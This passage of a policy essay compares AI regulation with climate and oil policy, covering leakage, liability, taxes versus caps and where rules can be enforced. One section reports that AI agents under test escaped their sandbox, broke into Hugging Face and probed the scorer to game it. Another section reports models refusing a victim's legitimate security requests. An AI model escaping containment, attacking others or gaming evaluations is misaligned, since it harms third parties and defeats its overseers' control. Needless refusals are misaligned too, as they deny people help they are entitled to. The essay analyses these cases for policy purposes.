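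OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no open access to the internet. The model behind most of what followed was a research model for internal use only.

Many of the AI agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, had problems that they apparently could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents kept going and looked for ways to cheat. They exploited weaknesses in a server that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, took control of some of its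 servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

An outside team investigated at OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

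The numbers are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The facts that matter for policy are less open to doubt, because OpenAI admits that an unreleased model attacked another company and that no human told it to.

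A rule on commercial use would not have applied, because OpenAI was using the model only for research. A release condition would not have helped either. OpenAI at first described a "pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but said in its August account that it never meant to release the model. Laws against hacking cover the act, but they generally require that a person intended it. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering the case, because its transparency duties extend to large developers' internal use of frontier models.

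In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude from this and similar incidents that the law should cover how companies develop and test models. They accept that better sandboxes might have contained the agents, but doubt that any sandbox will hold a capable enough model that is trying to get out. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee containment.

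A use rule can reduce this kind of harm only indirectly, by making models less profitable to develop. The indirect effect is strong for oil, because producers will not keep extracting oil that nobody burns. It may be weaker for AI, because a developer may run the same dangerous tests whether it expects a million customers or a hundred million. A production control restricts the tests directly, but it can backfire if the work moves to developers with weaker sandboxes, much as a limit on oil production can backfire if dirtier oil replaces cleaner oil.

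### Progress instead of depletion

Oil companies usually exploit cheap deposits first, so the remaining oil tends to cost more to extract. By contrast, reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve. As more outsiders can afford it, S rises and the leakage from a production control grows. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore suggests that such controls may determine "not whether but *when*" an ability becomes available, and to whom. A delay can still be very valuable if people use it to prepare.

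Falling costs also undermine the case for applying to AI Harstad's proposal that a coalition buy foreign fossil fuel deposits and leave them in the ground. The plan works for fuel because nobody can create new deposits to replace the ones the coalition buys. If a coalition paid every marginal developer to stay out of frontier training, new developers would appear within a year, and some might be founded to collect the payment.

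Technical progress has helped climate policy by making clean energy cheaper, in some cases cheaper than coal. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI in the same way. If that is right, users have fewer substitutes when a restriction raises the price, so D is smaller and a larger share of any supply cut leaks.

Learning between developers works in the other direction, reducing leakage. Albrecht argues for subsidies on the grounds that when one developer's work teaches others, the whole industry's costs can fall as it produces more. If the leading developer stops, its followers lose a source of ideas and may produce less even though the price has risen. Leakage would then be negative, which cannot happen in the simple oil model. The short lag of open-weight models could mean either that followers learn a lot from leaders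 or that they make good progress by themselves.

### AI as a defence against AI

AI can help counter some of the harms it creates, whereas burning more oil does nothing to clean up the pollution from oil already burned. For example, a model that can find security flaws can also help repair them, so restricting it may reduce protection as well as danger.

Hugging Face ran into this problem during the attack. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* reports that commercial frontier models refused when the company's staff asked them to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

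Wider access also helps attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, which revealed the flaws, before users received them.

Suppose that attackers using a model do $10 billion of damage a year and defenders using it prevent $6 billion of other damage. Withdrawing the model from everyone would reduce losses by $4 billion. But if attackers could still do half their damage with other models while defenders lost all their protection, losses would instead rise by $1 billion. A restriction on oil backfires only if the replacement is much dirtier or the rule drives whole plants abroad, whereas a restriction on AI can backfire just because attackers find a substitute more easily than defenders do.

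In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel makes a broader case of this kind, based on the 1990s debate over the Kyoto Protocol. Broughel distinguishes prevention, which means regulation, from resilience, which means a richer society that can cope with many dangers. Broughel also warns that a pause in AI development could give rogue states and criminals the upper hand. Broughel considers eight scenarios for advanced AI, finds resilience the better choice in four and prevention in none, and so would make resilience the default. This count is weak support for that default, because in all four scenarios either there is no danger to prevent or prevention is impossible. Broughel's table leaves the choice open where the danger is real and prevention is possible.

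### Which climate results carry over

The leakage formula works reasonably well for chips. If a coalition includes most of the world's chip production, outsiders should offset little of a supply cut at first, and only a few firms in a few countries would have to take part. As with fossil fuels, the coalition can also steady the world price by cutting its own demand along with supply, which gives outsiders less reason to build new factories.

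The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophe can justify a strong response. Resources applies this argument to AI, where it also holds, but it doesn't help decide whether to constrain production or use. Broughel adds the fair warning that almost any cost can look worthwhile against a small chance of saving humanity.

For chips, unlike oil, a cut in supply leaks much less than a cut in demand, at least until manufacturers elsewhere catch up. Once a developer has released a model's weights, a cut in supply leaks more than a cut in demand, as it does for oil, but the difference is far larger because a limit on the number of copies leaks almost completely.

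Hoel starts from the premise that limits on supply and demand are equivalent when every country takes part. This holds for oil because each barrel is burned once, but not for AI models, because one training run can support any number of uses. A worldwide cap on training runs would not limit how much models are used, and capping use might not prevent any runs, so governments would have to choose which to limit even if they all acted together.

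The theory of climate treaties also leaves out the temptation to quit for fear of falling behind a rival. A country that quits an oil treaty gains by buying or selling at a better price. MacCarthy and Beier describe AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that slows down while a rival races ahead might lose permanently and decisively. Countries with the same fear would be tempted to quit an AI treaty even if the treaty didn't change the price of chips.

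## Which approach costs less when harm depends on the use?

A tax or limit on AI models falls on harmless and harmful uses alike. The targeting principle, a guideline from the economics of taxes and trade, holds that a government corrects a harm most efficiently by acting directly on whatever causes it. A penalty for drink-driving, for example, gives drinkers a reason to take a taxi without penalising people who never drive drunk. Rationing alcohol or cars could also reduce drink-driving, but it would penalise those people and give drinkers no particular reason to take a taxi. The principle assumes that officials can identify the harmful act and stop most of it, and much of the argument over AI is about whether they can.

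### When is a ban cheaper?

Suppose people use a model for three things. Drafting documents is worth 100 a year and causes no harm. Medical triage (sorting patients by urgency) is worth 40 and causes 20 of harm, but a safeguard costing 5 removes the harm. Attacks on computer systems are worth 1 to the attackers and cause harm H to everyone else.

A ban on the model yields 0, since it ends the good uses along with the attacks. Use rules that require the safeguard and stop nine attacks in ten yield 100 from drafting and 35 from triage, less the net harm of the remaining attacks:

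135 − 0.1 × (H − 1)

The ban is better only if H exceeds 1,351, about ten times the value of all honest uses combined. That threshold depends heavily on the share of attacks the use rules stop.

| Share of attacks stopped | Ban is better if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 136 |
| 50% | 271 |
| 90% | 1,351 |
| 99% | 13,501 |
| All | Never |

Increasing compliance from 90 to 99 per cent raises the threshold tenfold. The choice between constraining production and constraining use therefore depends on actual compliance rates, and above all on the few attacks that get through.

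The table assumes that the ban works perfectly and that the use rules cost nothing to enforce. If the ban missed one attack in twenty because some attackers had another model, it would cost less than use rules that stop 90 per cent only if H exceeded 2,701. A ban that stopped no more attacks than the use rules would never be worthwhile. If the ban worked perfectly but enforcing the use rules cost 20 a year, the threshold would fall from 1,351 to 1,151.

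A charge on compute is less drastic than a ban. Suppose the three uses take equal amounts of compute and the charge adds 2 to the cost of each. The attackers gain only 1, so they give up, while drafting and triage continue. Together with the safeguard rule, the charge yields 135 however large H is. The money raised doesn't reduce this total because it is a transfer to the government. The charge works only because the attackers value the compute least. If an attack were worth 50 to the attacker, a charge high enough to stop it would stop triage first.

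### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually regulated technology by how people use it. No single law governs how computers are built, and someone who hurts another person with a hammer is legally responsible without any special law on making hammers. Perault adds that rules on development burden startups more than large companies and don't change a fraudster's liability for fraud. In Perault's view, prosecutors may need training and money but mostly have the laws they need. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the essay on its website.

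The point about startups applies less to the rules California and New York have since passed, because few startups train models with 10^26 operations. The hammer is also a convenient example, since one person can do only limited damage with it, so H, as used in the example above, is small.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares AI developers to a carmaker. If the law held the carmaker responsible for a suicide bomber's use of a car, Howell argues, the company would sell cars only under contracts that let it keep control of them, and the public would lose many good uses as well as the bad ones. This is a strong objection to making developers liable for everything others do with their models, but a weaker one to requiring them to test for specific dangers, as carmakers must crash-test their cars.

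In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will go to customers or to the victims of a phishing scam. Safeguards inside the model must therefore either refuse many honest requests or let many dishonest ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They think regulators are right to concentrate on use, though they also support rules that require developers to be transparent.

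These defences reduce H. If they halved the damage from each attack, the pre-defence H at which a ban becomes worthwhile would roughly double to 2,702. Reducing the victim's exposure may therefore be the cheapest option, and neither a production control nor a rule on the attacker does that.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on what developers may release burden companies that have harmed nobody and cut off the public's access. They also argue that such limits gain only a few months, because open-weight models are that close behind. But a ban that short also deprives people of only a few months' help with drafting and triage, so its short duration isn't by itself a reason to reject it. Whether defenders use the time matters more. Kapoor and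 Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders some time, but admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in defence.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if future AI were a superintelligence, limiting who could obtain it would seem an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" step. They consider that future unlikely. They therefore disagree with advocates of production controls partly about the size of H, and the targeting principle cannot resolve that disagreement.

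### Adopting a risky technology sector by sector

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a formal model of a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but every year without one makes it less likely.

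A sector should switch once its gain in current output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is what the sector would lose if it could not. At first, only sectors with little potential for damage pass this test. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and riskier sectors also pass, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually.

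In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent a year, η is one half, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a disaster would be worse, while a short delay would only slightly reduce the large future benefits. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefit, faster progress should instead speed up adoption.

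The decades reflect the numbers chosen for the example more than anything known about AI. The example assumes that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were two years, μ would fall to 8.4 per cent in two years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology.

In the model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The right tax on a sector covers the expected damage that falls on others. With the example's starting numbers and the slower rate of progress, a sector that would do damage worth 5 times its output, and bear 2.24 times its output itself, should pay about 99 per cent of its output in tax. A sector that would do damage worth twice its output, and bear 1.41 times its output, should pay about 21 per cent.

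A regulator may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector. A uniform tax helps by delaying adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. It can produce the ideal result only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the ones where firms themselves have the most to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman give social media as a counterexample, because AI-generated disinformation could damage democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A tax high enough to deter the platforms would also delay adoption in safer sectors.

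They propose barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe, while letting the others use it freely. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage they cause. They see the EU AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses as a similar approach.

The model supports rules that vary by sector over uniform rules, but it helps little in choosing between use rules and production controls. It assumes that the new technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the government does, which rules out slowing its development. It also assumes that sectors barred from using the technology obey, which schools and insurers might do but criminals would not.

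### Harms that liability does not prevent

Engler (2022) argued in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that regulation should focus on the company that uses AI to make a decision. A developer selling a general-purpose model for hiring or medicine would have to hand over the model itself, so that the buyer could test it fully and take full responsibility. Engler admitted that this would do nothing about "proliferation harms", such as fake pornography and harassment, which come from a model's mere existence and easy availability. Sharing models more widely would probably make these harms slightly worse.

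Other harms, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents during testing, have no responsible user. Still others may be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, a problem economists have studied since long before modern AI.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared liability for accidents with safety standards set in advance. Someone spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm h, society does best when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. But a person who faces only liability minimises

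x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

where q is the chance of a lawsuit if harm occurs and y is the person's total assets. A low q or y makes the harm look smaller than it is and leads to too little care.

Suppose the probability of an accident, p(x), is 1/x, where x is spending on care in millions of dollars, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. The developer should spend $100 million on care, which brings the probability of an accident down to 1 per cent. If the developer has $800 million in assets and an even chance of facing a lawsuit, it will act as though the harm were $400 million. It will spend $20 million and leave a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Care and expected harm together will cost society $520 million instead of $200 million.

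A safety standard avoids this problem but creates another, because the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each developer is. If half of the developers could do $10 billion of harm and the rest only $100 million, the best uniform standard would require each to spend about $71 million on care. The safer developers should spend only $10 million, and the dangerous ones should spend $100 million. Shavell found that combining liability with a standard is best unless liability is very weak. In this example, liability is too weak to add anything, since it would lead the dangerous developers to spend only $20 million. If they had $8 billion in assets and were certain to be sued, it would lead them to spend $89 million, more than the standard requires.

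An anonymous hacker is an even harder case than this developer, because the hacker has few assets and will probably never appear in court. Perault's advice to enforce existing law against wrongdoers therefore works best against businesses with a reputation and money to lose. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell added administrative cost to the comparison and concluded that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

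Chen et al. reach a similar conclusion in a recent model of AI products. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to give their products the right amount of autonomy and do enough research on general safety. But no liability rule is fully efficient for research on extreme risks, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### Optimistic developers

Liability can fail even when developers could pay for all the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic about its product than society is. The developer can release the product to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. If the developer and society agreed about the risk, full liability would lead the developer to make the right choices about testing and release.

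If the developer and society disagree about the chance of harm, liability for damages doesn't lead the developer to the right decision for society. Suppose that a release would earn the developer $1 billion and might cause $10 billion of harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, so the expected damage is $2 billion and the release is a mistake. The developer puts the chance at 2 per cent, expects to pay $200 million in damages and goes ahead.

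A tax charged before release could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. A developer that had to report its beliefs would exaggerate its worry to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first limits the number of test users, unless the risk is low enough for immediate release. After the test, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. It also works when the developer could not pay for all the damage.

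They measure that outcome by society's beliefs, though, so a regulator who is wrong about the risk will enforce the mistake. The two stages also require that the developer can withdraw the product after the test. If release is permanent, as it is for open-weight models, the regulator must decide whether to allow it using only what is known beforehand. Because testing starts with a finished product, the scheme restricts release but not training.

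The result also depends on how economists set up the model. In a 2023 version of the same paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The later version cites 2025 work by Joshua Gans in which taxes set in advance succeed completely. Guerreiro and colleagues get a different answer because the developers in their model have private beliefs about the risk.

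Other recent models are about how a regulator should learn. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans showed in 2024 that faster adoption may be justified if people learn about AI's harms by using it and can stop using it. This qualifies Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) favour limiting the number of users and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in, because such limits perform well even when the regulator doesn't know how firms learn. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing a limited test voluntarily.

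### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is trying something close to staged approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physicians review its work in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. They must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, check the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

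The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and relaxes the rules only for the services described in the company's proposal and safety protocol. All other laws still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue. Utah has thus added a test to the combination of a standard and liability that Shavell recommended.

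If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 per cent. If they find none among 500, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. This may be reassuring for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them. But the same test would provide almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in a million uses and kills thousands of people.

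An earlier Utah pilot covers drugs with more serious risks. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers these safeguards meaningful.

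Others are less satisfied with the pilot. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about it, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and warns that a modest step on refills could preview much broader use of AI in medicine.

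The Utah pilots show how narrow a use rule can be. A limit on training could not distinguish acne cream from antidepressants, let alone the 100th patient from the 501st. But officials must negotiate with one company about one product at a time. The pilots also rely on a check that existed before AI, because pharmacies do not dispense prescription drugs without a valid prescription. A use rule for hacking could not rely on a check like this, since hackers don't need anyone's permission to act.

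### Taxes, caps and thresholds

A government that has decided which activity to limit can tax it or cap it. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that this choice matters when companies know their own costs and the regulator doesn't. A tax sets the price, but the regulator can't predict how much of the activity will remain, while a cap sets the amount at an unknown cost to companies.

Suppose a government wants to cut a risky activity by 10 units. It expects cutting the tenth unit to cost 10 and prevent 10 of harm, and each further unit to cost 1 more than the one before. But its estimate of each unit's cost is equally likely to be 4 too low or 4 too high. A tax of 10 per unit produces a cut of 6 units if costs are high and 14 if they are low, while a cap produces a cut of 10 in both cases. Whether the tax's error or the cap's is worse depends on how quickly the harm from each extra unit of activity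 rises.

| Rise in harm per extra unit of activity | Average loss from the tax | Average loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (gentle) | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 (steep) | 25.6 | 1.6 |

The losses are measured against the cut that a fully informed government would choose. In general, the tax beats the cap by

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the error about costs (16 here), c is the rise in the cost of each further unit cut (1 here), and b is the rise in harm in the table's first column. The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger. Guerreiro and colleagues give the intuition for the second case: if costs are relatively flat, a small mistake in the tax causes a large mistake in the quantity.

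If damage rises steeply past some threshold, a cap is safer than a tax. This favours Christoph's tradable compute permits over a compute tax only if damage rises steeply with the amount of compute in use. But doubling the compute spent on drafting and triage doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If the danger begins when someone trains a model that can design a weapon, the government needs to cap the number of such models or the number of people who can use them.

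A ban on a particular use is also a cap, set at zero, so Weitzman's test gives no inherent reason to prefer production controls. But this reasoning applies only if the cap holds. If a single attack could be ruinous, a use rule that stops nine attacks in ten still leaves the activity above its threshold. A limit on training or release could keep it below the threshold as long as only a few companies can build the model and none of them loses the weights.

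## Where can each kind of rule be enforced?

The cheapest place to enforce a limit on pollution may be far from where the pollution is released. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) worked out where the US government should collect a tax on greenhouse gases. The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 working oil refineries, so collecting the tax from refineries would cost far less than measuring every vehicle's emissions.

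Metcalf and Weisbach would collect the tax on coal from the country's 1,438 mines. For natural gas, one of their two options is to collect it from the 500 largest well operators, which produced more than 93 per cent of the gas. Adding the refineries brings the total to 2,084 collection points, or 2,139 with the 55 places where gas can cross the border. They allow 3,000 points for covering 80 per cent of US emissions, which leaves room for importers of other fuels. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019) gives about 2,300 points for the same 80 per cent and about 6,000 for close to 90 per cent. On those figures, covering the first 80 per cent takes about 29 collection points per percentage point of emissions, and covering the next ten takes about 370 per percentage point, because those emissions come from scattered sources such as landfills.

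Collecting the tax this early works because a tonne of a given fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it. It also makes little difference who pays, since a refinery will pass the tax on in the price of petrol.

Some greenhouse gases lack this fixed link between what is sold and what is emitted. Nitrous oxide emissions from farmland depend on the soil and on how the farmer works it, so a tax on fertiliser could match emissions only on average. It might also lead farmers to spread more manure, which releases the same gas. AI is more like farming than oil refining in this respect, because the sale of a chip reveals little about the harm that will follow.

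Metcalf and Weisbach would exempt fuel that nobody burns from a carbon tax, or refund the tax on it. For example, a refinery could prove that it had turned oil into asphalt. A government that taxed compute could in principle refund the tax on harmless uses, but a cloud company can't prove that a model trained on its chips will never help anyone break into a computer.

Moving upstream doesn't always reduce the number of collection points for a carbon tax either. American power companies ran 1,470 coal-fired generating units, about as many as there were mines, and power stations burned 93 per cent of the coal. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no carbon pricing scheme collected at the source. The EU's trading system, for example, applied to power plants and large factories.

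### From one machine maker to millions of users

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what regulators could do at each stage of the AI supply chain, from chip makers to end users. The table divides the chain slightly differently.

| Step | Number of actors | What an inspector can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines | 1 (ASML) | Where each machine goes | What the chips will do |
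| Advanced chip factories | TSMC makes about 90% | Number and type of chips | Who ends up using them |
| Chip designers | 3 main ones | Buyers and shipments | Resale, rental and purpose |
| Large cloud companies | 3 main ones | Customers, chip-hours, energy | Purpose, and developers' own data centres |
| Frontier developers | 5 to 10 in the US | Training, tests, security, internal use | What customers do with the answers |
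| Downstream developers | Tens of thousands for one early model | A product's purpose and error rates | Faults in the upstream model |
| Deployers | Probably millions | Effects on patients or job applicants | Harm during development |
| Users | Hundreds of millions at least | The harmful act, usually afterwards | Offenders who are anonymous or abroad |

The estimate of the number of American frontier developers comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. *Mapping AI Policy* cites a count of roughly twelve frontier labs. It is harder to establish how many developers have passed a legal threshold, because outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not tell whether OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had passed 10^26 operations.

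The numbers rise quickly further down the chain. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, reported that tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes. The last two rows of the table give only orders of magnitude.

Inspecting chip makers takes few officials, but restricting their sales mostly harms honest customers. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that export controls hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work.

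Cloud companies already measure each customer's chip-hours and energy for billing, so reporting them to a regulator would add little expense. But close tracking could expose customers' secret training methods. Officials with the power to cut off a company's compute might also use that power against firms they dislike.

Inspectors can see much more at a developer, but they need rare expertise, and the developer may learn to pass the required tests without making its models safer. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators can't rely on such tests because nobody can foresee every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist at the time of the test. It recommends continuously evaluating models in real use instead.

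Officials can measure errors in real decisions at hospitals and banks. Repeating these measurements in every industry is expensive, and a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may face conflicting rules from two agencies.

Inspectors at the point of use also miss problems that occur earlier. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. An inspector visiting hospitals or employers would not have seen any of these incidents.

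### Can officials see and withhold compute?

Advocates of production controls often favour enforcing them through compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons: compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), easy to quantify, and produced by very few companies. There is a separate dispute over what to count, but events since 2025 provide some test of the other three claims.

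Large training runs are detectable because they need so much electricity. The paper's figures imply about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and would draw roughly 128 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A developer willing to train more slowly is harder to detect, because 10,000 chips could complete the same run in about 290 days while drawing only 13 megawatts. That smaller cluster could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just 29 days. The paper also warns that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that developers may learn to spread training over many locations.

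Locating a data center doesn't reveal what happens inside it. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and an outsider watching the power supply would have learned nothing about it. A 2023 executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity to the US government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

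Denying someone access to AI chips requires the cooperation of whoever holds them. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but a data-centre company such as Megaspeed has no commercial reason to turn away Chinese firms. The customer checks in the US rule of November 2026 give it a legal reason, but they can't be applied to smuggled chips whose holders never report to anyone, or to home computers running small open-weight models.

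The claim that the supply chain is concentrated holds up best. *Mapping AI Policy* puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and ASML's share of the most advanced chip-printing machines at 100 per cent. Its sources are a study from 2021 and a book from 2022, so the figures may be out of date, but no rival to ASML has appeared. The United States can't control the chain alone because important parts of it are in the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. American officials can more easily regulate the largest cloud companies, which have their headquarters in the United States.

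Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to find ways around it. Some analysts think export controls have helped China's chip industry by encouraging investment, while others think this fear is exaggerated. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that a shortage of chips may also have pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find training methods that need less compute. If so, chip controls can weaken the link between compute and ability that they depend on.

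### Regulating developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose enforcing rules on the company itself instead. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise many banks as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI system similarly needs constant monitoring, since users keep finding ways around its safeguards.

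Part of the argument is that rules triggered by a model's training compute miss capable models. OpenAI's small o3-mini, which probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Both models work through a problem before answering, and o1 does better when it has more computing time for this, so its ability depends on inference as well as training. Developers can also run dozens of small models as a team. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour would avoid the problem of measuring compute but give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

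Other dangers aren't tied to any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two working together might not be.

A company-based rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and report major decisions in between. The duties could stop at these reports or go as far as permanent inspection, as at nuclear plants.

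This approach covers the Hugging Face incident better than most. An inspector responsible for the whole company could examine its sandboxes and monitoring whether or not the company meant to release the model. California's SB 53 already partly takes this approach by setting a revenue threshold and imposing duties on internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety depends on a model's surroundings, but they would still regulate developers first because they expect frontier companies to build and control the most widely used systems. They add that a user is unlikely to detect a model that is trying to deceive or blackmail them.

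They also argue that use rules can cost more than rules on developers. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would "decide" who saw the advertisement. The example is a better argument against that bill's definition of a decision than against use rules in general, since legislators could have limited the duty to software that ranks or rejects applicants.

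One objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to evade it. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This seems right for American companies, because officials can demand their accounts, but less so for foreign ones.

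Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. If the cost of reaching a given ability halved every year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years, far below their threshold. They answer that the largest developers would still pose special risks and need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and worry that restrictions on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

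A developer that stopped its research would also fall outside the sample rule within two years, even if it still held dangerous weights and sold access to them. Legislators could close this gap by covering any company that had ever passed the threshold and still held the resulting models.

### Gatekeepers for rules on use

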